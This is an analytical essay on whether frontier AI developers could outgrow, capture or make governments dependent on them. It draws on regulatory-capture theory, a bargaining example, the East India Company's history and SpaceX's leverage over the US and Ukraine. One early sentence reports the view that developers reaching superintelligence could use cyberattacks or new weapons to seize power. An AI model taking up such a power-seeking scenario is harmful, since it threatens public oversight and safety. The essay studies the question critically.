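# Could AI companies outgrow or capture the states meant to control them?

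## What it would mean for a company to escape state control

Frontier developers are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. A developer's home state is the state where it has its headquarters and main staff, and whose orders it must obey first. For three of the leading developers, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, that is the United States. As governments come to rely on AI, they might gain power over it, or developers might keep or gain more power over it than governments have. Developers could do so because governments cannot judge what the companies build, cannot do without it, or depend too much on the companies' money and former staff.

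The argument that states can control AI companies rests on the power to coerce, which George Stigler (1971), in *The Theory of Economic Regulation*, described as the one resource a state shares with nobody, however powerful. A state can tax a company, ban its products and jail its managers. AI developers have no armies, and their data centers stand on land that some government polices.

The argument that companies could escape state control starts with their knowledge of how the technology works. Public money drove American work on nuclear physics, space exploration and the internet, so officials were involved in those technologies from the start, but they are mostly not involved in developing AI. In *The AI Balance of Power*, Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations (2026) compares about $3.3 billion of federal spending on nondefense AI research in fiscal year 2025 with more than $109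 billion of private American investment in AI in 2024. The two figures measure slightly different things, and the first excludes military spending, but the gap is too wide for that to matter much. *Architecture Without an Architect* (2026) argues that states can regulate markets and restrict supplies, but private firms decide what to build, how fast, with which safeguards and when to release it.

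*Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* (Stead and Hobbs, 2026) follows the sociologist Max Weber in defining power as an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favors, even when others resist. In the same sense, a state or company has decisive power over AI if it can determine how the most capable AI is built and used even when the other objects. A government that leaves a developer alone because it approves of what the developer is doing has not lost control. Open disputes are therefore the best evidence of who holds power, but they would not reveal a company that had completely won over its government, because that government would never start a dispute.

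### Outgrowing, capture and dependence

A developer would outgrow its home state if it gained so much wealth, capability or force that the state could no longer compel it. The standard precedent is the East India Company, which by the nineteenth century had a private army and collected taxes (Singh and Reuel, 2025, *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox*). For AI developers, this is mostly a concern about the future. Segal writes that developers who achieved superintelligence, an AI that surpasses people in every field, could use cyberattacks or new weapons to seize power. That worry is greatest if one developer gets far ahead of the others.

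A captured state still has its laws and police, but its officials choose to use them for the industry's benefit or not at all.

Dependence is the case in between. The state could compel the company and would like to, but it will not accept the consequences. Its armed forces or tax offices may run on the company's models, or it may fear losing investment or falling behind a rival country. Stead and Hobbs describe how an actor that controls computing power or models that governments and critical systems rely on could use that position to dictate terms and resist governance.

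These conditions can be hard to tell apart from outside. If a government announces a rule and drops it after companies complain, any of them could be the cause, but the government may also have considered the complaints and found them correct. The difference matters for remedies, because a second supplier would help a dependent government but not a captured one. The conditions can also reinforce each other, since officials who cannot replace a supplier have a reason to adopt its point of view.

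States and AI companies may also work together, a possibility the word "escape" hides. Singh and Reuel object to treating them as natural enemies, because governments subsidize their own developers and developers supply governments with surveillance and military tools. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) likewise says the US government may become more closely intertwined with the companies. If a government and a company want the same thing, years may pass before a dispute shows which could overrule the other.

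### What each side holds

States have many ways to control companies besides bans. Singh and Reuel list fines, antitrust suits, compulsory audits and export controls. They add that a government can restrict an AI developer's access to chips, electricity or public computing resources, or require outside safety tests that slow a release. The government is also a large customer and can take its contracts elsewhere. Any of these can give the government leverage, the ability to make another party give way by threatening to withhold or impose something.

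The developer controls the models and employs the people who understand them. It can keep the details to itself, as OpenAI did when it declined to disclose the size, training data or computing budget of GPT-4. Governments then need their own technical staff, computing power and access to the models to check what the developer tells them. The developer can also spend money on lobbying and choose which country gets its new investment. A threat to move the company abroad is weaker than it sounds, at least against the home state, which has jurisdiction over the staff and can restrict chip exports.

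Other states are worse placed to control AI companies. According to *Sovereign by necessity* (2026), the United States and China control about 90 percent of the computing power behind frontier AI, and no other country built any of the fifty highest-ranked foundation models. Nearly all other countries get the technology through cloud services, so they depend on foreign firms' commercial decisions and foreign governments' regulatory decisions. Segal suggests that companies could cut weaker states off from models or data in a dispute over taxes or content rules. Defying a small country that imports AI is therefore much weaker evidence that a company has escaped state control than defying the US government.

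### Capture and how to prove it

Regulatory capture is a process by which rules or regulators come to serve the regulated industry at the public's expense. The idea goes back largely to the Chicago economist Stigler, although Carrigan and Coglianese's chapter on his article notes that the phrase does not appear in it. Stigler argued that an industry, as a rule, acquires its regulation and benefits from it. Industries want subsidies, barriers against new competitors, curbs on substitute products, and fixed prices from the state, while political parties want votes and resources. A rule that costs each voter a few dollars and earns an industry millions will have a well-funded sponsor and hardly any opponents, because even learning about it is not worth the ordinary voter's time.

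The article's most detailed evidence concerns trucks. In the early 1930s, when trucks were taking freight from the railroads, every American state limited their size and weight. Texas and Louisiana allowed a payload of 7,000 pounds on trucks that served two or more railroad stations, and 14,000 pounds on trucks that served only one and so did not compete with the trains. Across the states, Stigler found looser limits where farmers owned more trucks, where rail journeys were long enough that trucks posed little threat, and where the roads were better. These factors explained about half of the variation in the limits for four-wheel trucks and a quarter for six-wheel ones. The pattern fits the theory, but the finding about roads is equally consistent with legislatures acting in the public interest, since heavy trucks ruin bad roads.

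The part of this most relevant to AI is the barrier to new competitors. A costly licensing scheme could look like a burden on frontier developers and still benefit them if no one else could afford it. Capture can therefore come through regulation as well as deregulation. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that the danger is greatest where innovation is fast, the industry knows more than the regulator, and resources are concentrated, all of which hold for AI. Legislators who know they lack expertise seek advice from those who have it, often the dominant companies. *The Closing Window* (2026) expects AI companies to grow in political and economic power, and warns that they may use their own systems to sway public opinion.

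Stigler's claim that industries acquire regulation is too strong, however. A fifty-year retrospective in ProMarket lists it as an overclaim, and Stigler himself concedes that large industries do not always get what they want. The deeper problem is that his method infers a regulation's purpose from its effects. Almost any regulation benefits someone, so finding a beneficiary does not show that the regulation was meant to benefit them.

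Daniel Carpenter and David Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, set a stricter test. On their definition, capture requires that regulation move consistently or repeatedly away from the public interest and toward the industry's, and that the industry bring this about by its own intent and action. It is not enough that the industry does well out of a rule, which can happen by accident or because the rule is a good one. Whoever alleges capture should therefore show three things:

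- an account of the public interest that evidence or argument could overturn;
- a shift in policy away from that interest and toward the industry's;
- deliberate action by the industry, effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

Carpenter and Moss's favorite cautionary example is an 1892 letter in which Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon afterward became US attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek the abolition of the new Interstate Commerce Commission. Olney wrote that the commission satisfied the popular demand for supervision while supervising almost nothing, and that it would grow friendlier to the railroads with age. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as proof of capture, but Carpenter and Moss reply that it proves only that one interested person predicted capture. They are just as careful about the revolving door, the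 movement of people between government posts and the companies those posts oversee. When a telecommunications commissioner casts a pivotal vote for the industry and joins one of its companies a year or so later, suspicion is reasonable, but nobody has yet shown that the job explains the vote.

Such strictness has a practical reason. *Regulatory Capture's Self-Serving Application*, a study of 41 rules and guidance documents at the US Food and Drug Administration, found that interest groups were more likely to call a process captured when they hadn't got what they wanted from it. In AI policy, the companies, their critics and their rivals all have such grievances.

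Carpenter and Moss admit that the test may miss real cases of capture, because intent is hard to document. The test also needs a standard for the public interest. In ProMarket, Carpenter proposes using the purposes written into statutes that a legislature has passed and the courts have upheld, but this helps less with a new technology on which the legislature has said little. So a failure to prove capture is weak evidence of its absence. Capture also comes in degrees. In its weak form, industry influence makes regulation worse, but the public is still better off than it would be without regulation.

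### Favors that nobody has to ask for

Charles Lindblom, a Yale political scientist, offered a different explanation in *Politics and Markets* (1977). *Politics is no Match for Business*, an essay on the book, sets out his reasoning. In a market economy, companies decide where to invest, whom to hire and which technology to use. Voters punish governments for unemployment and stagnation, but a government cannot order companies to invest. It can only make investing attractive. An official who understands this will give business a privileged position without having to be "bribed, duped, or pressured" into it.

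The essay's example is Tesla's car factory in Brandenburg, a thinly populated German state that badly wanted the jobs. To accommodate the plant, the authorities had to change zoning plans, build roads and move a railroad station two kilometers. Yet environmental tests and appeals by civic groups kept the permits provisional into 2022, and production missed its planned start in July 2021. Elon Musk, who runs Tesla, complained about the rules and waited. This is consistent with Lindblom's argument. A 1978 review of his book in The New York Review of Books stresses that business does not win every negotiation, but that no government can risk displeasing it radically.

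This is closer to dependence, because a government that confronts the industry would lose investment. It is not capture by Carpenter and Moss's standard, since the industry need not have done anything. But Lindblom was writing about business as a whole, and his argument is weaker for a single firm. If several developers want to build in a country, its government can risk offending one of them.

### A bargaining example

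Dependence shifts the terms between a state and a firm. Suppose cooperation is worth 100 units in total, with the state getting capable AI and the firm getting revenue and permission to operate. Each side also has a fallback, which is what it would have without an agreement. The state's might be 40, from other suppliers and its own staff, and the firm's 30, from other customers. An agreement then creates a surplus of 100 − 40 − 30 = 30. If they split the surplus equally, the state ends up with 40 + 15 = 55 and the firm with 30 + 15 = 45.

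| Situation | State's fallback | Firm's fallback | Surplus | State gets | Firm gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both have alternatives | 40 | 30 | 30 | 55 | 45 |
| The state becomes dependent | 10 | 30 | 60 | 40 | 60 |
| The state makes a credible threat | 10 | 0 | 90 | 55 | 45 |

In the second row, government offices have built their work around the firm's models and let the alternatives lapse. The firm's share rises from 45 to 60, even though the firm itself is no stronger. In the third row, the state threatens to cut the firm off from its other customers if the talks fail, and the firm believes it. The split returns to 55 for the state and 45 for the firm, because under this rule the state's share depends only on the difference between the two fallbacks. But a breakdown would now destroy 90 units of value, compared with 30 in the first row.

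The equal division of the surplus assumes that the two sides are equally patient and equally averse to risk, as Abhinay Muthoo (2000) explains in *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory*. The example also assumes that they know each other's numbers and can divide the gains in any proportion. If one side can wait longer, it gets more. Muthoo cites Margaret Thatcher's government in Britain, which had the Coal Board stockpile a year's worth of coal before it faced the miners' union. A government could prepare for a dispute with a developer in the same way, by keeping a second supplier ready.

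The arithmetic also depends on what "fallback" means. It suits a case in which talks may collapse for reasons neither side controls. If a fallback is instead an option that a party could choose to take, Muthoo shows that it has no effect unless it is worth more than what the party would have received anyway. Both sides would then get 50 in every row of the table, since none of the fallbacks exceeds 50. The example is therefore a guide to the direction in which dependence shifts the outcome, but not to the size of the shift.

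A threat works only if the other side expects it to be carried out, and a company may doubt a state's threat when carrying it out would also hurt the state. In the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over military use, for instance, the department labeled the company a supply-chain risk while American forces were still using its model. A developer also knows better than any ministry what its next model can do, and Muthoo explains that such gaps in information can prevent deals that would have benefited both sides. If negotiations break down, the cause may therefore be bad guesses more than the strength of either party.

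### Which part of the state, and what to ask

Unlike the state in the example, real states are made up of presidents, agencies, legislatures and courts, which have different aims and can act against each other. *Architecture Without an Architect* describes an American case in which one administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a measure to control the spread of AI technology abroad, and the next declined to enforce it and moved to rescind it, while keeping and adapting the controls on advanced chips. A company that outlasts a policy in this way may owe more to an election than to its own leverage. Similarly, a company that beats a ministry in court has used one part of the state against another, but it has not escaped state control, because it still obeys the court.

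Four questions help in judging a confrontation between a company and a government. The first is what each side wanted, since a party that gives up something it never cared about has not lost. The second is what each could do without the other at the time, since a replacement that is three years away is no use in a dispute that lasts three weeks. The third is who gave way, on which points, and to which part of the state. The fourth is what else could explain the outcome. A government may have retreated because a court forced it to or because its officials changed their minds on the merits, and a company that complied may have been about to do the same thing anyway.

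## The East India Company and the British state, 1757 to 1874

The East India Company started as a London trading firm and became the government of most of India. Britain took a century to bring that government under the Crown. William Dalrymple (2026), a historian who has written four books on the company, presents this history as a warning about today's technology companies, including AI developers, in his August New York Times essay *What It Took to Dismantle the Most Powerful Company in the World*. He argues that a state can bring even a company with its own army under control, but that Britain did so only after the company had done its damage in India.

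### How a trading company came to rule

Elizabeth I chartered the company in 1600, giving it a monopoly on English trade east of the Cape of Good Hope and the right to found colonies and wage war. Phillips and Sharman (2020), in *Outsourcing Empire*, call such bodies company-states, meaning merchant associations that also held government powers such as making laws, minting money and raising troops. The historian Linda Colley, reviewing the book in the London Review of Books, explains that rulers granted these powers because they wanted Asian trade but lacked the means to pursue it themselves, and because they already shared authority at home with churches, cities and great landowners.

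For its first 150 years the company was weak in India. It rarely had more than a thousand soldiers, and local rulers generally refused to let it build forts. It began to expand its forces in the 1740s, when the rivalry between Britain and France spread to India. With help from regular British forces, it took power in Bengal after the Battle of Plassey in 1757. At Buxar in 1764, about 7,000 of its troops beat nearly 40,000, according to the National Army Museum's *Armies of the East India Company*. A year later the Mughal emperor, by then too weak to refuse, gave it the right to collect taxes in Bengal, the richest province in India. These taxes helped pay for the conquest of other provinces.

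Estimates of the size of the company's army differ. *3rd Bengal cavalry 1897*, an article on the military history site Weapons and Warfare, gives figures that add up to about 18,000 men in 1763 and 154,500 in 1805. Dalrymple puts the army at 200,000 in 1803, roughly twice the size of the British Army, and Colley puts it at a quarter of a million in 1815. By 1851 the total was 289,529 men, about one in six of them British, including some royal troops. The company's London head office had as few as 35 staff for much of the eighteenth century.

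The revenue figures are firmer, because Parliament made the company file accounts. Nogues-Marco (2020), in *Measuring Colonial Extraction*, compiled them from the company's budgets, in pounds of the time:

| Year | Gross revenue in India | Share from land tax | Share from opium | Military spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1787–88 | £7.1 million | 78% | 4% | £3.1 million |
| 1802–03 | £13.8 million | 78% | 4% | £6.6 million |
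| 1817–18 | £18.3 million | 71% | 5% | £9.3 million |
| 1832–33 | £18.1 million | 61% | 7% | £7.3 million |
| 1857–58 | £31.7 million | 48% | 22% | £16.0 million |

Much of the growth came from new territory. The company controlled land with about 30 million inhabitants in 1765, and Britain directly ruled 145 million people in India by 1859. But the taxes were also heavy. In the 1850s they took about 8.5 percent of India's output, the same share as in the United Kingdom, although India's population was much poorer.

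### The company's friends in Parliament

A parliamentary inquiry in 1693 found that the company had been using its shares to buy influence with ministers and members of Parliament. Dalrymple writes that it then turned to backing candidates who favored its policies. By the early 1770s about 40 percent of the House of Commons owned its stock. More than a fifth of its directors sat in Parliament at some point. Company men could buy seats in "rotten boroughs", constituencies with so few voters that a patron could in effect sell the seat.

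Bowen (2009), in *People*, a chapter on East India Company investors, notes that anyone could buy the company's stock and that stockholders took part in its decisions. A politician with shares therefore had a reason to protect the company and a say in how it behaved.

The Treasury also had a financial interest in the company. Customs duties on the company's imports at one time supplied a tenth of the government's revenue. By the end of the eighteenth century, the company was spending about £8.5 million a year in Britain, equal to a quarter of government spending. Ministers hoped to raise more money from the company. The Journal of the American Revolution's *The East India Company and Parliament's "Fateful Decision" of 1767* (2019) recounts how William Pitt the Elder, who led the government, preferred taxing Indian profits to taxing the American colonies. His ally William Beckford advised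 him to look "to the East and not to the West" for money.

The company's bribery in the 1690s was probably capture. In the later period, many members of Parliament held its shares, which gave them a motive to favor the company but does not prove that it got its way. In 1773 the House of Commons voted to limit the company's dividends, even though many members were shareholders. Dependence explains the events of that year better than capture does.

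### How Parliament took control

A famine in Bengal in 1769 and 1770 killed perhaps a fifth of the province's people, according to Dalrymple. Nogues-Marco puts the toll at 30 percent, or 10 million. The company went on pursuing its land revenue. Its share price then collapsed. On June 8, 1772, Alexander Fordyce, a Scottish banker who had speculated heavily in the company's stock, disappeared, leaving debts of £550,000. His bank failed, another followed within a week, and the crisis spread across Britain and into Europe. By the fall, the company's directors were asking the government to rescue it.

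In 1773 the state lent the company £1.4 million. That year Parliament also passed the Regulating Act, which was meant to improve the company's management, and a companion act that capped dividends and directed profits toward paying down debt. The company had to accept conditions because it would otherwise have gone bankrupt. Parliament could demand some oversight, but it was in no position to let the company fail, because British public credit relied heavily on the company's stock.

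The rescue also hurt Britain abroad. To help the company earn the money back, Parliament passed the Tea Act, which let it ship its unsold tea directly to America and undercut the colonial merchants. That December, men in Boston threw tea into the harbor, and within three years the colonies had declared independence. The Tea Act worsened a quarrel that ended in Britain's defeat, but Dalrymple gives it too much of the blame when he writes that it lost Britain thirteen colonies. The colonists had already boycotted British goods during the dispute over the Sugar Act of 1764.

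The next big step was the India Act of 1784, the work of Pitt's son, William Pitt the Younger. It created the India Board, whose government commissioners controlled the company's administration and revenues in India. The company kept its trade but had to submit accounts every year. Its need for money had again given Parliament an opening. Nogues-Marco describes all of Parliament's interventions between 1767 and 1784 as exchanges for financial relief. Parliament also had political reasons to act, because Britain had just lost America, which made India its most important possession, and the company's conduct there disgusted many people at home. Edmund Burke, a member of Parliament who called the company "a state in the disguise of a merchant", became its best-known critic.

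In 1788 Burke also led the impeachment of Warren Hastings, who had governed Bengal for the company. The trial lasted seven years and ended in Hastings's acquittal.

The charter gave Parliament a more reliable opportunity, because it came up for renewal every twenty years. In 1793 Parliament extended the company's monopoly but let in more private traders. In 1813 it ended the monopoly on trade with India. By then, Colley writes, readers of Adam Smith had come to see monopoly trading companies as backward. In 1833 Parliament ended the monopoly on trade with China. The company stopped trading altogether and governed India in trust for the Crown.

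Shareholders did well out of the 1833 settlement. Parliament guaranteed their dividends, to be paid from Indian taxes ahead of other charges, and moved the company's debts onto Indian revenue, so directors and shareholders were not liable for them. Shareholders had given up the trade and much of the power but kept their income, which probably made the change easier to accept. Parliament renewed the arrangement in 1853 without setting an end date.

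In 1857 Indian soldiers of the company's Bengal Army rebelled, and local rulers and thousands of civilians joined them. The war killed hundreds of thousands of people. It also ruined the company's finances. Military spending reached £16.0 million in 1857–58, up from £9.7 million five years earlier, and the deficit was £7.9 million. In 1858 Parliament transferred the company's rule, property and army to the Crown. Indian taxpayers continued to fund the dividends until the stock was bought out under an act of 1873. The company was dissolved in 1874.

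### Why it took so long

Dalrymple counts 85 years from the Regulating Act to the Crown's takeover. Whether the state took that long to gain control depends on what counts as control. The India Board had legal authority over the company's government eleven years after the Act, and by 1833 the company was close to being a contractor running India for the state.

Yet the conquests continued after 1784. Revenue almost doubled in the fifteen years after 1787–88, and the company was still fighting wars of expansion in the 1840s. This was partly because letters between London and India took months and commanders did not wait for them. But the British government also had little reason to object, since Indian taxes and Indian debt paid for the wars and the company's troops fought for British interests in Egypt, Java and China. Nogues-Marco stresses that Parliament approved the way the company spent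 its revenue. Some of the delay in restraining the company therefore happened because the government was content with what it was doing, not because the company was too strong to stop.

The Bengal famine came before Parliament had imposed any serious supervision on the company, but two later famines happened under the India Board. One in 1791–92 killed an estimated 11 million people, and one in 1837–38 killed about 800,000. Historians disagree about how far policy was to blame. Nogues-Marco argues that the company kept collecting taxes in bad years and neglected irrigation while it spent heavily on its army. The economic historian Tirthankar Roy puts more weight on nature, poor scientific knowledge and a state with little money. Nogues-Marco's revenue figures are evidence against the claim that the state had little money, at least by the 1850s. Whatever the causes, government supervision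 did not prevent mass death, and Dalrymple concedes that Britain's exploitation of India continued much as before after 1858. Parliament had taken control of India from the company, but Indians had no votes in Parliament, and how much a state's control of a company benefits other people depends on the state's aims.

### How well the comparison fits AI companies

Dalrymple bases the comparison on technology companies' political spending and their growing military role. In June 2025, for example, the US Army made OpenAI's chief product officer a lieutenant colonel in a new reserve unit, alongside executives from Meta and Palantir. He acknowledges that these companies have no standing armies or conquered territory.

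Geography makes AI developers easier to control than the East India Company was. The company's soldiers and tax collectors were half a world away from Parliament, while a developer's managers and engineers mostly live in its home state. Countries that import AI have less hold over its developers, so the comparison is closer for them. StratNews Global's *India's Second Colonization* warns that foreign firms could hollow out India's sovereignty by dominating its information flows and digital infrastructure. It reports on Allison Stanger's essay "The AI Raj", which likens AI giants to the company.

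The law, on the other hand, favors AI developers. The company needed a new charter every twenty years, so if Parliament did nothing, its privileges lapsed. An AI developer has no charter to renew and can carry on unless a legislature passes a new law to restrain it. Its lobbyists therefore often only need to block a bill, while the East India Company's lobbyists had to get one passed at each renewal.

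Developers are also less likely to need a government rescue, at least while investors remain keen. Anthropic raised $65 billion in May 2026 (Herbst 2026, *The Charter*). If investors stopped providing that money after governments had come to rely on the models, ministers might, as in 1773, have a chance to set conditions for a rescue but be strongly tempted to offer easy terms.

Phillips and Sharman give a reason to expect states to prevail eventually. They argue that company-states declined because war became larger and more expensive, which led European states to build stronger governments and treat war as a state responsibility. The Dutch East India Company, once more powerful than its English counterpart, was already in decline by the 1720s, and the Dutch state took over its territories after it was dissolved in the 1790s. They conclude that companies can no longer act as independent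 powers, since none can have private aircraft carriers or fighter squadrons. Colley objects that a modern company would not need them if its technology could control or subvert the weapons of others. Her objection is fair and applies to advanced AI. But her example is Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, which Western critics accuse of serving Beijing. If they are right, Huawei has not escaped the control of its home state.

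The British precedent is least comforting on timing. Parliament took eleven years to get from its first serious act to a board with real authority over the Company, and it took a financial crisis and a lost war to get that far. By comparison, ChatGPT, which brought AI chatbots to a mass public, came out only four years ago.

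## SpaceX, Starlink and governments that cannot easily replace them

Several armies rely on SpaceX, the rocket and satellite company that Elon Musk founded in 2002, although it governs no territory and has no soldiers. In 2025 the White House considered canceling the company's government contracts and reportedly found that it could not do without most of them. SpaceX is therefore a good case for studying how governments depend on companies.

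### What governments buy from SpaceX

SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket launches military and scientific satellites, and its Dragon capsule takes astronauts to the International Space Station. The company carried out 85 percent of American launches in 2025, according to Politico reporting quoted in Political Wire's *Space Force Scrambles as SpaceX Retires Its Major Rocket* (2026). SpaceX reports in its prospectus, *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), that it has launched more than 80 percent of the mass sent into orbit worldwide in each year since 2023, although much of that mass is its own satellites.

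Those satellites make up Starlink, which provides fast internet almost anywhere through a dish about the size of a pizza box. SpaceX had about 9,600 of them in orbit in March 2026. They account for more than 60 percent of all satellites, according to Reuters' *Pentagon spars with SpaceX over Starlink price hike* (2026). Armies use Starlink to connect their units, fly drones and aim artillery. SpaceX also sells the Pentagon a military version, Starshield, whose terminals can use both the ordinary satellites and a separate, more secure network. US government agencies provided a fifth of the company's $18.7 billion revenue in 2025, according to Washington Technology's *SpaceX's S-1 lays out its government work and market ambitions* (2026).

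A rival rocket takes years to bring into service, because its maker has to design it, build a launchpad, get through some failures and persuade customers to build satellites that fit it. The US Space Force ran into this problem in 2026. SpaceX has stopped taking Falcon 9 bookings for launches after 2028 because it wants to replace the rocket with the much larger Starship. By late October, Starship had flown 14 times and put payloads into orbit once (Dominik, 2026, *A New Era for Space Launch?*), and many military satellites aren't designed for it.

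When the Space Force tried to book launches for three future missions, SpaceX declined and no other company offered to take them. Politico's explanation, summarized in *Pentagon blindsided as Musk's SpaceX disrupts military satellite program* (Boggioni, 2026), is that booster problems had grounded United Launch Alliance's Vulcan rocket earlier in the year, and Blue Origin's New Glenn had exploded in May on the company's only Florida launchpad. A senior Space Force official played down the concern, but a former one said the service was "freaking out a little bit".

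A competing satellite network is even harder to build, because it needs a great many satellites and a way to launch them. Amazon and OneWeb are building networks, but both are far smaller than Starlink. The European Union signed a contract in December 2024 for its own network, IRIS², with about 290 satellites and service planned for around 2030. According to Semafor's *SpaceX keeps NASA key contracts following Trump spat* (2025), other countries are looking for alternatives because Musk is unpredictable.

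### Who controlled Starlink in Ukraine

Early in Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, a cyberattack that Western officials blame on Russia disrupted a satellite operator's service. Starlink quickly filled the gap. SpaceX supplied the first terminals itself, and by April 2025 Ukraine had received more than 50,000, some of them from Poland, Germany and the United States.

In September 2022 Musk refused Ukraine's request for Starlink coverage near Crimea, which it wanted for an attack on Russian ships at Sevastopol. His biographer Walter Isaacson wrote that Musk had ordered existing coverage switched off because he feared Russian nuclear retaliation. Musk replied that there had never been any coverage there, and Isaacson later conceded that his account was flawed. SpaceX was receiving no US funding for the service at the time, according to Fortune (2023), so Musk had no contract with Washington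 that required him to fulfill the request.

A second incident that month went further, if the reporting is right. Reuters' *Musk shuts down Starlink service as Ukraine reclaimed territory* (2025) cites three people who said Musk told a senior engineer to cut coverage in areas including Kherson, which Ukrainian troops were trying to retake. Staff deactivated at least a hundred terminals. Drones watching Russian forces lost their connection, artillery units struggled to hit their targets, and a Ukrainian military official said that the encirclement of a Russian position at Beryslav failed as a result. Ukraine later took the town. Musk had written a few months before the report, "We would never do such a thing," and SpaceX called the report inaccurate but did not identify any errors.

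If the three people are right, a businessman interfered with an offensive by an army that his own government was helping. But there is no sign that Washington told him to restore the service and he refused. Some senior US officials also feared nuclear escalation, and Reuters could not establish whether anyone at the White House or the Pentagon spoke to him about the outage afterward.

In September 2022 SpaceX asked the Pentagon to take over the cost of Starlink in Ukraine, which it estimated at nearly $400 million for the following year, according to a letter that CNN obtained. After the letter became public, Musk said that SpaceX would keep paying. In June 2023 the Pentagon announced that it had a contract with SpaceX for service in Ukraine. The contract probably gave the US government more say, because a paying customer can negotiate terms that the recipient of a gift cannot. But that September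 two Democratic senators, Jeanne Shaheen and Elizabeth Warren, were still asking the Pentagon why Musk, and not a US official, was deciding when Ukraine could use the network.

It was still hard to tell who was in charge in 2026. In mid-October, Ukrainian drones began losing their Starlink and Starshield connections above about 160 kilometers per hour, which is too slow to catch Russia's jet-powered attack drones. Ukrainian officials said that SpaceX had imposed the limit. *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House* (Banco and Slattery, 2026) cites sources who traced it to the US government. The limit returned along the whole front in November (Reuters, *Zelenskiy says Starshield speed limited again, hampering Ukraine's defences*, 2026). *100% of Starshield missions were failing by day three* (Katola, 2026) reports that SpaceX denied having changed anything and that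 senior Ukrainian officials suspected someone was pressuring them during peace talks.

Secretary of State Marco Rubio had assured Ukraine that Starshield was more under US government control. President Volodymyr Zelenskyy said SpaceX appeared to have restricted it anyway, according to ABC News' *Zelenskyy warns Starshield restrictions threaten Ukraine's energy defenses* (2026). Musk maintained that he had restricted only Starlink, and this was still disputed on December 2, according to Vivdych's *Who capped Ukraine's Starshield?* (2026), published that day.

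The October limit did less damage than Ukraine feared. The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, found that Ukraine's interception rate against jet drones fell from 77 percent to about 74 percent, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *ISW finds Ukraine's jet-drone defenses remain strong despite Starshield problems* (2026). Who holds power depends heavily on who ordered the limit, though Ukraine could do little about it either way. If the White House ordered it, the US government was using SpaceX against another country. If SpaceX acted alone, it restricted a military system that US officials believed they controlled.

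### The quarrel between Trump and Musk

Musk had backed Donald Trump financially and briefly advised him in the White House. In June 2025 he attacked Trump's main spending bill, saying it would increase the deficit. Trump threatened to end the contracts and subsidies of Musk's companies. Musk responded that SpaceX would decommission its Dragon spacecraft, but withdrew the threat within hours. Senator Warren pointed out in a letter to Rubio that Dragon was the only American craft able to carry astronauts to and from the space station. Lawyers at NASA felt they had to work out whether Musk's threat counted as notice that he was terminating the contract.

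The White House then told the Pentagon and NASA to gather details of SpaceX's federal contracts, worth about $22 billion. Four people familiar with the order told Reuters that it was meant to prepare possible retaliation. *Trump officials reviewed SpaceX contracts, found most too critical to cut* (2025) reports that on June 9 an official at the General Services Administration, which handles much federal purchasing, asked agencies for "scorecards" listing each contract's value and any alternatives to SpaceX. The Wall Street Journal, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Aides Found Most SpaceX Contracts Were Vital* (2025), described the aim more mildly as finding waste and reported that officials decided they could not eliminate most of the contracts because the Defense Department and NASA needed them.

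The finding is fairly convincing because the administration had a motive to reach the opposite one. But the agencies that filled in the scorecards were SpaceX's customers, and few officials will describe their own programs as dispensable. The reports, which rely on unnamed sources, support the conclusion that cancellation would have been very costly, but not that it was impossible.

Musk kept his contracts but did not win the quarrel. He withdrew his threat first, and Congress passed the bill in July over his objections. Each man had made a threat that would have badly hurt his own side. In the bargaining example, a state can recover its share by making a credible threat, but Trump's threat stopped being credible once the review showed how much carrying it out would hurt the government.

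SpaceX did better in a price dispute the following year. The United States began bombing Iran on February 28, 2026, and within weeks SpaceX executives told the Pentagon that it was paying about $5,000 per terminal for a service worth closer to $25,000. The terminals were guiding LUCAS drones, cheap weapons that dive onto their targets and explode. Pentagon officials objected that the $25,000 was a monthly fee meant for aircraft, while these drones used the connection for minutes or hours. They agreed to pay anyway, which almost doubled the cost of each drone from about $30,000. Musk called this account by Reuters "false", and a Pentagon spokesman called it "wrong", but neither explained why.

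If the account is accurate, SpaceX used the Pentagon's dependence when the Pentagon could not wait, but it obtained money rather than a say in the war. Musk came closer to claiming a say when he wrote that using commercial Starlink terminals for weapons broke the terms of service, and that SpaceX shut down terminals it found being used that way. The Pentagon denied breaking its agreement. It said it was looking for other suppliers, but it was also considering more than 3,500 additional Starshield subscriptions.

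### After the merger with xAI

SpaceX became a frontier AI developer on February 2, 2026, when it acquired xAI, Musk's AI company. xAI makes the Grok models and had bought the social network X the year before. In May, SpaceX published the filing for its Nasdaq listing, which gave outsiders their first detailed look at its finances. The filing also showed that outside shareholders would have little control, because Musk's special shares carry ten votes each and let him choose a majority of the board as long as he holds most of those shares.

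SpaceX lost $4.9 billion in 2025, and Starlink was its only profitable business, according to Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* (2026). But Anthropic, a rival AI developer, has agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing power. At that rate, Anthropic would pay $15 billion a year, about four times what SpaceX earned from the US government in 2025. The government's threat to take its business elsewhere would then matter less.

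The deal also shows how control of physical infrastructure can give a company leverage. Anthropic competes with Grok but now runs some of its work on machines that belong to Grok's owner. The contract limits what SpaceX can do, but when it ends, SpaceX can raise the price or keep the machines for itself, and Anthropic could not immediately replace that much computing power. A government that used Anthropic's models would also depend partly on SpaceX, perhaps without having chosen to.

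SpaceX hopes to start putting data centers in orbit as early as 2028. They would still be subject to the law there. Under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, a state keeps jurisdiction over the space objects it registers, and SpaceX needs an American license to launch the data centers.

### What Washington could still do

The US government has strong powers over SpaceX that it has barely used. It licenses the company's launches and its use of radio frequencies. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to put defense orders ahead of other work, and it might have covered the three missions SpaceX declined. Under the Communications Act, the president can also take control of radio stations and equipment in wartime. SpaceX's headquarters, factories and main launchpads are in the United States. Musk's quick retreat over Dragon is consistent with his knowing all this.

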